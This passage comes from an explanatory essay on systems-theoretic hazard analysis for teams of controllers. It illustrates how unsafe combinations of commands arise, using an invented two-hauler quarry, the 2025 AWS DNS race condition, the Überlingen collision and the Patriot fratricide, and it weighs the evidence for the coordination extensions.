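| Each hauler | The other's position on the ramp | The other hauler, directly or through site control | Early enough to start braking at least 40 metres apart | They detect each other at 30 metres and cannot stop in time |
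| Hauler at the loading face | An order to move away from loose rock | Operator | Within a few seconds of the rock moving | It stays under the falling rock |
| Site control | Confirmation that a hauler is obeying a stop command | That hauler | Within 2 seconds of the command | It sends another hauler towards one that is still moving |
| Site control | Notice of changes to a hauler's brakes or software | The hauler's owner | Before the hauler's next trip | It plans traffic with the wrong stopping distance |

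The quarry currently has no channel for sending either hold or for sharing one hauler's position with the other. The table also shows a conflict that the diagram does not. The operator must wait for a hold before sending A up the ramp, but must move A within seconds when rock comes loose. If B is already coming down, the operator cannot do both unless A has somewhere else to go, so the company may need to clear a refuge at the bottom of the ramp.

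A Penn State simulation reported by Neogi and colleagues gives some support for treating the freshness of information as carefully as its content. It modelled a day of 60 drone flights delivering cookies and gave one vehicle a weakening battery that could leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied what information each team member had and when members checked on each other. No form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly, and accuracy varied significantly with both the information available and the timing of the checks. Monitoring also added to the members' workload and to the information they had to exchange. An assessor who writes "at most 2 seconds old" in every row may therefore create a workload or communication problem, and should keep the tightest limits for the rows where calculations show they are needed.

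### Dependencies that escape the map

Several of the protections in the table may rely on the same thing, which no row lists. Suppose the position reports, both holds and the operator's order to leave the loading face all travel over the same radio network. If that network fails, site control loses track of the haulers and, at the same moment, the operator loses the means of moving one. Woods (2025) points to the same problem on a much larger scale in the October 20, 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing to other companies. Services across a wide area failed together because they were built in layers on tangled infrastructure.

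Dependence on a shared map is harder to notice, because systems that use the same map can agree even when it is wrong. If site control and both haulers use a survey that puts the top of the ramp 15 metres too far down the slope, a hauler that stops on the last 15 metres will report that it has left the ramp. Site control's check can't catch the error because it relies on the same survey.

Clock errors can let outdated reports pass the freshness limits. Site control calculates the age of a position report by subtracting its timestamp from the current time. If hauler B's clock is 5 seconds fast, a 6-second-old report appears to be 1 second old and passes the 2-second limit. B could have moved 30 metres since sending it.

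To find such cases, an assessor can add a column to the table for what each row relies on, such as a network, map, clock, satellite signal or power supply, and then sort the rows by it. Anything that appears in several rows belongs in its own box on the diagram, with a row in the table for whoever maintains it. Some dependencies inside the members will remain hidden. For example, the two firms may have bought positioning receivers with the same software fault from the same supplier, and neither would discover this alone because neither has the other's parts list.

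## Finding commands that are unsafe in combination

Once the control structure is complete, the assessor works out when each command in it would create a hazard. Ordinary STPA does this for one controller and one command at a time. STPA-Teaming, the extension in Kopeikin's thesis, adds a search for hazardous combinations of commands from several controllers.

### The form of an unsafe control action

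Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard that can follow. In one of their examples, an aircraft's automatic brake controller provides the brake command during a normal take-off. The hazard is that the aircraft slows down after passing the speed at which the pilots must commit to the take-off. The context is essential because the same command is safe after landing, and engineers would not build in a command that was always dangerous.

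There are four types. The first column of examples comes from the aircraft brakes and the second from the invented quarry.

| Type | Aircraft brake controller | Invented quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Does not brake after landing | The operator does not send A away while rock is coming loose above it |
| Given | Brakes during a normal take-off | The operator sends A up while B is coming down |
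| Mistimed | Starts braking too late after touchdown | The operator sends A away only after the rock has fallen |
| Held for the wrong length of time | Stops braking before the aircraft is slow enough to taxi | Site control stops holding B at the top before A has left the ramp |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Commands that carry a number or a direction have subtypes, such as braking too weakly or on one side only, but these fall under "given". The last type applies only to commands that last for some time. If designers replace one continuous brake command with separate "start" and "stop" commands, the analyst finds the same problems under "mistimed".

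The context must describe actual conditions and leave out what the controller believes. "The operator sends A up while B is on the ramp" is a proper entry. "The operator sends A up believing the ramp is empty" includes a cause, which belongs in STPA's fourth step. The analyst also ignores safeguards at this stage. The haulers' obstacle sensors might stop them in time, but the entry stays on the list because in STPA the analyst assumes the worst case, in which the sensors do not help.

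If a command is plainly dangerous but doesn't lead to any hazard on the list, the list is probably incomplete. In the invented quarry, the operator might send A off while the loader's bucket is still over it. The only hazard listed is opposing travel on the ramp, so the assessor would have to add one for a hauler that drives away while the bucket is over it.

### Sixteen combinations on one ramp

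The four types are proven complete only for a single command, so an analyst can fill in every row for every controller and still miss what happens when two controllers act at once. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore list every way a team of controllers can give or withhold a set of commands, and the analyst looks for a context in which each combination would be hazardous.

In the invented quarry, site control and the operator can each give two commands, "send A" and "send B", so there are four yes-or-no choices and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Kopeikin and colleagues write these as 16 rows, but with two commands they also fit in a 4 × 4 grid. In this context, A is waiting at the bottom, B at the top, and the ramp is empty.

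| | Nobody sends B | Only site control sends B | Only the operator sends B | Both send B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody sends A** | Neither moves | B moves | B moves | B moves |
| **Only site control sends A** | A moves | Conflict | Conflict, split | Conflict |
| **Only the operator sends A** | A moves | Conflict, split | Conflict | Conflict |
| **Both send A** | A moves | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

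Nine combinations release both haulers, six release one and one releases none. In seven of the nine conflicts, at least one controller sends both haulers, so an analyst could find the conflict by studying that controller alone. In the two marked "split", each controller sends a different hauler, which is harmless by itself, and the conflict arises only when the commands are combined. The near-collision in the quarry was one of these two, with site control sending B and the operator sending A.

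The hazardous combinations change with the context. If rock is coming loose above A, the four combinations in the top row become dangerous because nobody moves A out of the way. The nine conflicts are still dangerous, so only three of the 16 combinations avoid both hazards. In those three, somebody sends A and nobody sends B.

The square also helps to judge a proposed remedy. Suppose the quarry company lets the operator keep "send A", to clear the loading face in an emergency, but takes away "send B". The three remaining yes-or-no choices give eight combinations, of which three are conflicts. Only one of those conflicts is split, but it is the one that happened.

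### Gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches

Kopeikin's procedure looks for four kinds of authority problem in a team, all of which could occur in the invented quarry. A *gap* exists when nobody gives a command that somebody should give. For example, rock comes loose and the operator expects site control to move A, but site control leaves emergencies at the face to the operator. An *overlap* exists when two controllers act where only one should, as with the ramp. Even two copies of the same command can do harm. In the square, "both send A" counts as equivalent to one controller sending it, but that would be wrong if A took the second copy as an order to make another trip.

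In a *mismatch*, the controllers' commands do not fit together. Site control might send A up before the operator has lifted the bucket clear, so only half of a joint action happens. A *transfer* of authority from one controller to another can also cause trouble. If the operator hands the ramp over to site control at noon, and site control starts sending haulers before the operator has stopped, both are briefly dispatching on the ramp. If site control starts after the operator stops, nobody is dispatching in between, and A may wait under loose rock for an order.

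### Which command starts or ends first

A list of which controller gives which command cannot show whether a handover is safe, because the same two commands may be safe in one order and dangerous in the other. Kopeikin and colleagues use a second table to cover order. Each row describes a case in which one controller starts or ends a command before another controller starts or ends a different one. For two controllers and two commands, the table has eight rows.

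To use it on the ramp, the analyst can treat "send B" as starting when B receives the order and ending when B leaves the ramp. In four of the eight rows, site control sends B and the operator sends A. The other four swap the two commands.

| Order of events | Result on the ramp |
|---|---|
| Site control starts "send B" before the operator starts "send A" | Hazardous if B has not yet left the ramp |
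| Site control starts "send B" before the operator ends "send A" | Hazardous if A is already on its way |
| Site control ends "send B" before the operator starts "send A" | Safe |
| Site control ends "send B" before the operator ends "send A" | Safe only if A started after B had left the ramp |

A trip takes 60 seconds, so the two trips overlap whenever the operator sends A less than 60 seconds before or after site control sends B, a window of two minutes. If each controller sent one hauler every ten minutes, at times unrelated to the other's, about one pair of trips in five would overlap, and the quarry company would notice within a day of starting work. A conflict with a window of a few milliseconds could go unnoticed through years of testing and normal use. An ordering table is more valuable for such a system because it lists the dangerous order however rarely it occurs.

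### Whether ordinary STPA would find the split conflicts

Ordinary STPA can describe both split conflicts. Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe control action to include the state of the process, the states of controllers, and previous actions. An analyst could therefore write that the operator sends A up after site control has sent B and before B has left the ramp, and add a matching entry for site control with the roles reversed. An analyst who started from the hazard of opposing travel and saw two command arrows to each hauler would probably write both entries.

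Whether an analyst does so depends on which conditions they include in the context. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes the usual practice of making a separate context table for each command. The table for the operator's "send A" would naturally cover whether A is full, whether the rock is stable and whether the ramp is clear. All three conditions can be satisfactory in the few seconds between site control's order and B's arrival on the ramp. The analyst would need another column for orders that site control has given but B has not yet carried out, and the procedure does not require one.

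Baumgart and Punnekkat criticize STPA more strongly, saying that it suits static, self-contained systems and cannot deal with the emergent behaviour of systems of systems. The ramp example does not support so strong a claim, because standard STPA can represent the conflict. STPA-Teaming relies less on the analyst's foresight, since its list includes the combination whether or not anyone thought of it.

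The form of the entry also affects the remedy. From the two ordinary entries, an engineer might derive two separate rules: the operator must check for B before sending A, and site control must check for A before sending B. Suppose the company links the two controllers and messages take one second to arrive. If both check within the same second, both find that the other has sent nothing, and both send a hauler even though each has obeyed its rule. An analyst who starts from the combination derives a single constraint, that the two commands must never be in force together. Two independent checks cannot guarantee that, so the engineer has to provide something that grants the ramp to one controller at a time.

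There is still little evidence from practice. Kopeikin's own trial found causes that an earlier STPA had missed. Bishop's thesis applied both STPA and the extension to laser links between aircraft, and found flaws in coordination as well as component failures. These findings support the two methods together more than the extension alone. A fair test would have separate teams analyze the same unfamiliar system, one with the extension and one without.

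### How the list grows, and how abstraction shortens it

If every controller can give every command, the number of combinations is 2ⁿ, where n is the number of controllers times the number of commands. A third hauler in the invented quarry would raise the total from 16 to 64, and adding a third controller as well would raise it to 512. Four controllers with four commands would have 65,536 combinations. Each combination may need checking in several contexts. The ordering table grows more slowly as long as the analyst compares only two events at a time. It has eight rows for the original quarry and, counted the same way, 72 for three controllers and three commands.

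The number of conflicts that arise only between controllers also grows. Suppose the enlarged quarry allows only one hauler on the ramp at a time. Of its 512 combinations, 490 release two or three haulers. In 42 of these, no controller sends more than one hauler, so an analyst who studied each controller separately could miss all 42.

Nobody could review such lists by hand with much care. Kopeikin's thesis manages the growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, which also automates part of the search. Abstraction here means leaving out some detail at first, so that one case stands for many. The invented quarry can illustrate the principle, though not the algorithm's exact steps. The analyst first treats site control and the operator as one team and considers only whether anybody sends A and whether anybody sends B. That leaves four cases in place of 16:

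- The team sends neither hauler (one combination).
- The team sends only A (three combinations).
- The team sends only B (three combinations).
- The team sends both (nine combinations).

With the ramp empty and no rock falling, only the last case is hazardous. The analyst can set aside the other seven combinations and expand the remaining nine to see who gave which command. In the enlarged quarry, the same step reduces 512 combinations to eight cases, four of them hazardous. The expansion is still long, but the analyst can write one constraint for each hazardous case and use the individual combinations to look for causes.

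Grouping combinations of commands is sound only if the details left out do not affect the hazard. If A drove off at once when the operator sent it but waited three seconds when site control did, "somebody sends A" would cover two different situations. A group that ignored duplicate orders would have the same problem if a hauler made two trips after receiving two copies of an order. An assessor should check a few combinations in each group judged safe before discarding it.

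*Extending and automating a systems-theoretic hazard analysis for requirements generation and analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a thesis that predates the extension, defines a mathematical structure for STPA so that software can carry out part of it. It also includes a way to detect conflicts between a system's safety requirements and its other requirements. In the invented quarry, this check could flag a rule to send each hauler up as soon as it is full, because that conflicts with the rule to hold A while B is on the ramp.

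### Two updaters and a deleted plan

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with an unsafe combination of commands. The controllers were simple programs that followed fixed rules and belonged to one company, so the outage is an analogue for failures in groups of autonomous agents rather than an example of one. It is useful because AWS published the order of events in unusual detail. Analysts already apply STPA to such incidents. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, for example, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) had workshop participants draw the control structure of a team that responds to software outages.

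AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a disruption that began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Customers' computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind the name change constantly, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic and in what proportion. Programs called Enactors then apply the plan, one name at a time. For resilience, three Enactors run independently in separate groups of data centres, and any of them can do the whole job.

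Like the two dispatchers in the invented quarry, the Enactors have no direct link with each other. This was deliberate, because every extra connection is one more thing that can fail, as the AWS engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript). The Enactors share a lock for each name, so normally only one updates a given name at a time. AWS chose not to extend the locks across names, to keep the system simple.

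Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one already in place. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor made this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every name. This second Enactor then began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and applied its old plan. The clean-up then deleted that plan, and with it every address for the name.

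Each step has a place in an ordering table:

| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| The slow Enactor starts "apply old plan" before the fast one starts "apply new plan" | No harm yet, since the old plan was newer than the one in place when the slow Enactor checked |
| The fast Enactor ends "apply new plan" before the slow one ends "apply old plan" | The old plan overwrites the new one, because the check is out of date |
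| The slow Enactor ends "apply old plan" at the main name before the fast one ends "delete old plans" | The clean-up deletes the plan in use, and the name has no addresses |

Putting an old plan into use would probably have done limited harm by itself, since many of the machines on it were likely still working. Deleting an old plan is routine when nobody is using it. The disaster happened because the old plan was put into use and then deleted. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, which disabled the automatic repair, so engineers had to correct the state by hand. According to Kazuya's transcript, they lost time because the DNS records had long random identifiers, which suited the software but were hard for tired people to read.

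AWS's engineers had evidently foreseen that an old plan might replace a new one, since they added a check for it. Ordinary STPA could have identified the same unsafe action, in which an Enactor applies a plan when a newer one is already in place. But one controller made the check at one moment, and the situation changed before that controller acted. The locks prevented simultaneous updates but did not stop an old update from following a new one. A lock on the quarry's ramp would have the same weakness. Hauler A might wait ten minutes for the ramp and then carry out an order that no longer made sense, so it would need to confirm the order after obtaining the ramp.

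Two engineers' models of an AWS outage show that finding an unsafe combination can depend on what the analyst counts as one command. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled a simplified version of the system in Spin, a program that checks every possible order of steps. Spin found an order in which a fast Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2, a slow Enactor then applies plan 3, and the fast one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a similar model in another language. In its first version, an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in a single uninterruptible action, and the fault could not occur. The fault appeared only when the modeller split the action into three.

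An analyst who entered "update DNS" as a single command in Kopeikin's tables would therefore have missed the conflict. The analyst should split a command wherever another controller can act between its steps. In the quarry, "send A" may need to become three steps: check the ramp, give the order, and drive onto the ramp. Splitting commands makes the tables longer, which is another reason to use the algorithm.

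Younas removed the fault from the model by making the dangerous steps uninterruptible again. In a real system, however, one slow Enactor could then hold up the others. Younas also points out that the models benefit from hindsight, since AWS had already explained what went wrong. The models show that a search of this kind can find the fault once somebody has modelled the right steps, but they give little evidence about whether an analyst would have chosen those steps beforehand.

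### The backlog after the repair

Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so recovery took more than four times as long as the original fault. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* reports that some customers had problems for up to 15 hours. AWS says a few database clusters were out of action even longer, until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

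Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. Without a lease, it cannot start new virtual computers on that server. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the failure. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that the attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming requests and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 the program had all its leases back.

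A second program then had to send network settings to the new virtual computers, and it too had a backlog. The load-balancing service, which spreads traffic across machines, began using some of these computers before their settings had arrived. In terms of the ordering table, one controller started "use this computer" before another had finished "connect this computer". Health checks on working machines failed, passed a little later, and failed again, so the service repeatedly removed machines and put them back. This overloaded the health checks and triggered automatic switching that took still more capacity out of use. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic switching, and the connection errors stopped.

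AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, and it could bypass the system that looks up account details if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The safeguard failed because its designers had prepared for a missing response ("withheld", in the language of unsafe control actions) but not for a wrong one ("given").

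After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans before turning them on again. Its other planned changes concern the recovery. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, test the lease-recovery process, and limit incoming work based on the length of the queue. An assessor who had tabulated only the Enactors' commands would have had no reason to propose these three changes, because separate controllers delayed the recovery, and their commands became hazardous only under conditions created by the first failure.

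## Explaining how coordination breaks down

AWS's engineers could plan repairs because they knew that the slow Enactor had applied an old plan after long delays made its only check out of date. A table of unsafe combinations doesn't include such explanations. In the invented quarry, site control might send B while the operator sends A because neither can see the other's orders, or because each expects the other to give way. A radio link between them would remove only the first cause.

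In STPA's fourth step, analysts search for causes and write loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe command could come about. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that this step "feels ad-hoc" compared with the fixed form for unsafe control actions. Thomas proposes a formal structure for scenarios too, so that beginners do not get stuck and reviewers can see what is missing. Groups of controllers probably need this structure more than single controllers do, because a cause may lie in the relation between two controllers and appear in neither one's description.

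### From a combination to its causes

Analysts look for causes in the controllers, the process, the command path and the feedback path. In the quarry, the cancellation of an order might reach B too late, B's brakes might let it roll onto the ramp, or B's position report might go missing. Kopeikin and colleagues treat the process and the two paths much as ordinary STPA does. They extend STPA by examining the controllers as a team.

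The search starts from one unsafe combination and has four steps. First, the analyst reasons about how control inside the team could have produced the combination. Second, the analyst looks for factors within the controllers, such as a wrong process model. Third, the analyst looks for collaborative factors by going through the nine dynamics, such as shared authority and lateral coordination. Fourth, the analyst considers any remaining factors. The table applies five of the dynamics to the ramp conflict, using invented causes.

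| Dynamic | Possible cause of the conflict | Remedy for that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shared authority | Both controllers may send either hauler, and no rule decides who gives way | Give one of them the final say over the ramp |
| Lateral coordination | Site control has no way to announce that B is about to move | Install a channel between them |
| Cognitive alignment | Site control counts B as on the ramp once it has given the order, and the operator only once B comes into view | Display orders that are given but not finished |
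| Transfer of authority | Site control hands the ramp to the operator for an hour, and they disagree about when the hour ends | Require each to confirm the handover and the return |
| Dynamic membership | The operator sends down a replacement hauler that site control cannot yet track | Refuse ramp orders for any hauler that is not reporting |

Some dynamics will yield nothing. A dynamic hierarchy cannot explain this conflict, for instance, because neither controller ever outranks the other.

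The value of tracing a cause is clearest when the obvious remedy is wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) examines one operator who approves or rejects plans that software proposes for a fleet of drones. One unsafe control action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. One cause is that the software updates its plan so often that the operator never stops reviewing. A manager might train operators to decide faster, but this would leave that cause in place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review takes 40 seconds and a new plan arrives every 30. Even a diligent operator could not then approve a plan in time. The software must therefore be constrained to leave a plan in place for longer than a review takes, unless the plan has become dangerous.

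### Coordination as a subject of its own

Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, started from the observation that hazard analysis gave little guidance on coordination between interdependent decision-makers. (This is Kip Johnson, not the E. B. Johnson who led the drone-fleet study.) The thesis adds steps to STPA and to Causal Analysis based on STAMP (CAST), which investigators use after an accident. The extended methods, STPA-Coordination and CAST-Coordination, both use guidance made up of four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination.

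Stensrud and colleagues applied the nine elements to the Norwegian drone swarm. The table informally defines five elements that they name and gives an invented example of each breaking down.

| Element | What it requires | Breakdown in the quarry |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Everyone knows whose command counts | Hauler A receives "go" from the operator and "wait" from site control |
| Communication | What one party needs to know reaches it in a usable form | The warning that B is moving is the ninth message in a minute, and the operator misses it |
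| Feedback | The sender learns what became of a command | Site control orders B to stop and never learns that B did not |
| Predictability | Each party can foresee what the others will do | B reverses when it meets an obstacle, and A's software expects it to stand still |
| Common understanding | The parties mean the same thing by the same words and data | "Clear" means clear of the loader to one and clear of the ramp to the other |

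Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination is not the same as communication. The Norwegian course supports this. Trainees managed up to three drones, and the system's spoken alerts, such as "new detection", worked but sometimes overwhelmed them, so they missed cues or reacted late. More messages would have made this worse. The researchers propose filtering alerts and ranking them by importance. They also found that a breakdown often involved several elements at once, so it is risky for an analyst to stop at the first one that fits.

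*A Systems‐Based Approach for Analyzing Interorganizational Coordination Within Port Risk Control Structures* uses the Port of Halifax as an example to examine how each arrangement between organisations contributes to accountability, predictability and common understanding. Two of these three elements are also on the Norwegian list. This overlap is some evidence that the elements are not arbitrary, but it is weaker because both groups of researchers drew on the same older research into how organisations coordinate.

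### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a forerunner of ACAS-X that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated the order, while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. So both aircraft descended, and they collided 43 seconds after the controller's first order.

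This was a split combination like the one on the quarry's ramp. The controller's order and the TCAS instruction to the Boeing each made sense alone, but together they put the two aircraft at the same height. The TCAS units had coordinated correctly and issued instructions in opposite directions. However, those instructions relied on both crews obeying them, and the design did not include the controller in the coordination.

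Several elements failed at once. Authority was unclear because the rules and airline manuals of the time did not clearly establish whether a crew should put the controller or TCAS first. Feedback failed because the controller's equipment did not show what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio in the last seconds, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and did not register the message. Predictability failed because the Boeing's crew had no reason to expect the Tupolev to descend.

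In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its procedures so that pilots follow the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. That constraint settles authority but doesn't improve feedback, so a controller can still contradict TCAS and a startled crew can still obey the controller. Controllers must therefore also stop directing an aircraft's climb or descent once it has received a TCAS instruction. They can do this only if someone reports the instruction in time, and under the 2002 procedures, pilots had to make that report during an emergency manoeuvre.

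Ordinary failures also mattered at Überlingen. Maintenance had disabled the Zurich centre's visual collision alert and main telephone lines, and one controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. A failure-based analysis could have found these problems, but probably not the contradictory instructions. Those look obvious in hindsight, but engineers had also had a warning seventeen months earlier, when a controller and TCAS gave a crew opposite instructions over Japan and two airliners narrowly missed each other.

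### A Patriot battery on its own

Johnson tested CAST-Coordination on an accident in which an American Patriot air-defence missile hit a friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The method had advantages over the official investigation reports in finding influences on the accident and producing recommendations.

Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in that campaign, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April. The Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile homing on the battery's radar, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query that separates friend from foe. The battery's crew had very little time, accepted the classification and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. British investigators thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. They also found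 that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

The battery could fire safely only if friendly aircraft identified themselves or someone with a better picture corrected it, and that night neither happened. An analyst looking for failures would stop at the identification equipment, and making it more reliable would certainly help. But analysing coordination also means asking why the battery kept its full authority to fire when it had lost the means of checking its own judgement.

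One possible constraint is that a battery without a link to its headquarters must not fire based only on its own automatic classification. Unlike the ramp constraint in the quarry, this one could lead to deaths, because a real missile would leave the crew no time to check the classification against another source. Even after identifying the coordination problem, an assessor would still have to decide which kinds of target the constraint covers and weigh the likely number of friendly aircraft in the area against the likely number of hostile missiles.

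### From "clear" to a constraint

The hypothetical quarry can illustrate each step from cause to constraint. Suppose the company installs a link between the operator and site control. It also adopts a rule that whichever of them wants the ramp must ask the other to hold all haulers at the far end until the requester reports "clear".

The operator asks for the ramp, site control holds B at the top, and the operator sends A up. As A pulls away from the loader, the operator reports "A clear". At the loading face, this phrase has always meant that a hauler is clear of the bucket. Site control's programmers took it to mean clear of the ramp, so the software releases B. By then A is 10 seconds into its trip and 50 metres up the 300-metre ramp. B enters at the top, 250 metres away. They close at 10 metres per second, so they will meet in 25 seconds, and the bend hides each from the other until it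 is too late to stop.

In the ordering table's terms, site control ended "hold B" before the operator's "send A" had ended. The cause is a lack of common understanding rather than a failure of communication or authority, because the message arrived promptly and the operator was authorized to send it.

Two remedies suggest themselves, and neither is enough. The company could have the operator say "A has left the face". That removes the ambiguity, but then no message ends the hold. It could tell the operator to report only when A is off the ramp, but the operator cannot see past the bend. Site control, however, already receives A's position. The programmers simply never connected it to the hold. The constraint can therefore read:

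*When the operator has the ramp for hauler A, site control must hold every hauler at the top until A reports a position at least 23 metres beyond the ramp. No other message may end the hold.*

The 23 metres allow 8 for the part of the hauler behind its positioning antenna and 15 for a survey error as large as the one that misplaced the top of the ramp. A late report does no harm because A is driving away from the ramp, so B only waits longer. A tester can check the constraint by stopping A at 50 metres, sending "A clear", and confirming that B stays where it is. The company owns site control, so it can impose the change without asking either hauler firm, but safety now depends on A's position reports.

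The analyst then has to analyze the revised design again. If A's radio fails halfway up the ramp, B never receives A's report and waits indefinitely. Somebody will ask for a button that releases B, and if the operator may press it after only a glance up the ramp, the original danger returns.

### What the applications have produced

Most published applications of these extensions concern military systems. Pennington's thesis, *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (2024), applied STPA-Coordination to a "loyal wingman", an AI-controlled aircraft that fights alongside human pilots. Pennington and colleagues recorded 54 hours of modelling for this analysis, or about 11 minutes per scenario if those hours cover all the scenarios in the thesis. They suspected that practice had sped up part of the work, and noted that the later steps required more creativity and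 knowledge of the system. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) followed with a journal article, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*.

In *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, Matarazzo (2025) studied one vertical relationship, in which one decision-maker ranks above another, in an autonomous satellite system from the US Air Force's research laboratory. Matarazzo wants engineers to use the method in the earliest phase of design, and cites studies suggesting that early decisions determine 80 to 86% of a programme's final cost.

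| Study | System | Reported result | Link to the method's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Uncrewed aircraft joining military and civil flight operations | Hazardous scenarios and recommendations beyond those in the official analysis | Johnson developed the method |
| Pennington | AI wingman | 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, leading to 83 design considerations | Johnson supervised the thesis |
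| Matarazzo | Satellite team | 139 design constraints | Johnson supervised the thesis |
| Stensrud and colleagues | Drone swarm | Breakdowns under all nine elements | The group works at Norway's defence research establishment |
| Kopeikin | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft | Causes that an earlier analysis had missed | Kopeikin developed the method, under Leveson's supervision |

These results show that people other than the developer can carry out STPA-Coordination in a reasonable time and produce findings specific enough to design from. They do not show how many accidents the designs will avoid. The number of scenarios depends partly on how finely an analyst divides them, since the same danger can be recorded as one scenario or five. A high count can also reflect the system more than the method. MIT's list of research on STPA includes a 2016 study of four automated parking designs, in which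 the highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent. Counts are useful there because the same analysts examined every design in the same way. The wingman's 290 and the satellites' 139 cannot be meaningfully compared, because one figure counts causes and the other counts constraints.

The drone-swarm study is the most independent of the five, but its evidence does not support one of its claims. Stensrud and colleagues derived constraints and training that they say directly improved predictability and clarity of authority. However, they watched trainees on a single course and report no measurements from before and after any change.

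The result of a comparison depends partly on the analyst's skill and effort. Johnson's comparison had the same weakness as Kopeikin's, since a second analysis has an advantage over the first. In both cases, the second analyst had also developed the method, and so knew it better than anyone and had every reason to keep looking. This is not evidence of bad faith, because the inventor of a new method has to be the first to use it.

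### Comparisons with less at stake

The proponents' best reply is a blind trial. In 2022, Faisal Jamal and colleagues gave a real system to two expert teams, one using STPA and the other HAZOP, the guide-word method. The system had flaws that had already led to a costly incident, and neither team knew of them. According to MIT's summary, the STPA team made critical recommendations that the HAZOP team missed and that would have prevented the incident. This is much stronger evidence than a count, because the incident had already shown that the flaws were real. However, the trial used only one team for each method, Thomas, one of STPA's leading developers, was a co-author, and it tested ordinary STPA without either coordination extension.

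Regulators have also tried STPA. In 2021, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed, and they judged it a suitable complement to existing work. Aviation authorities, including the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined its benefits and limitations in a 2024 report. Thomas co-wrote the reports on both studies.

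Researchers outside that circle tend to be favourable, with reservations. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reviews several of their comparisons. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA covered the most important hazards. A study of groups of mobile robots rated it above bowtie analysis, which draws the causes of an event on one side and its consequences on the other, but recommended using both. A fourth team applied STPA and three other methods to automatic braking and found that each had advantages and disadvantages. Adriaensen (2022) tried STAMP and two other systemic methods on a robot that works beside people, and found that each added something to the traditional view of risk. In the car study by Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA and STPA each found hazards that the other missed. Together, these results support using STPA alongside an older method, but they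 provide little evidence about the extensions for coordination.

Leveson goes further in a January 2026 white paper on MIT's list, writing that systems-based safety has significantly reduced accident rates in many industries, especially aviation. Aviation has become safer, but engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades, so we can't tell from the trend how much any one approach contributed. Nor is the trend evidence for methods as recent as Johnson's and Kopeikin's.

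Another gap concerns repeatability, or whether two competent teams using the same method on the same system would find the same causes. The blind trial could not test this because its teams used different methods. A related 2020 thesis by Rachel Cabosky, which Thomas supervised, examined how much certain errors in the control structure change STPA's results. Neogi and colleagues call for relevant, reproducible research as a basis for safety in systems where people and machines share control of an aircraft.

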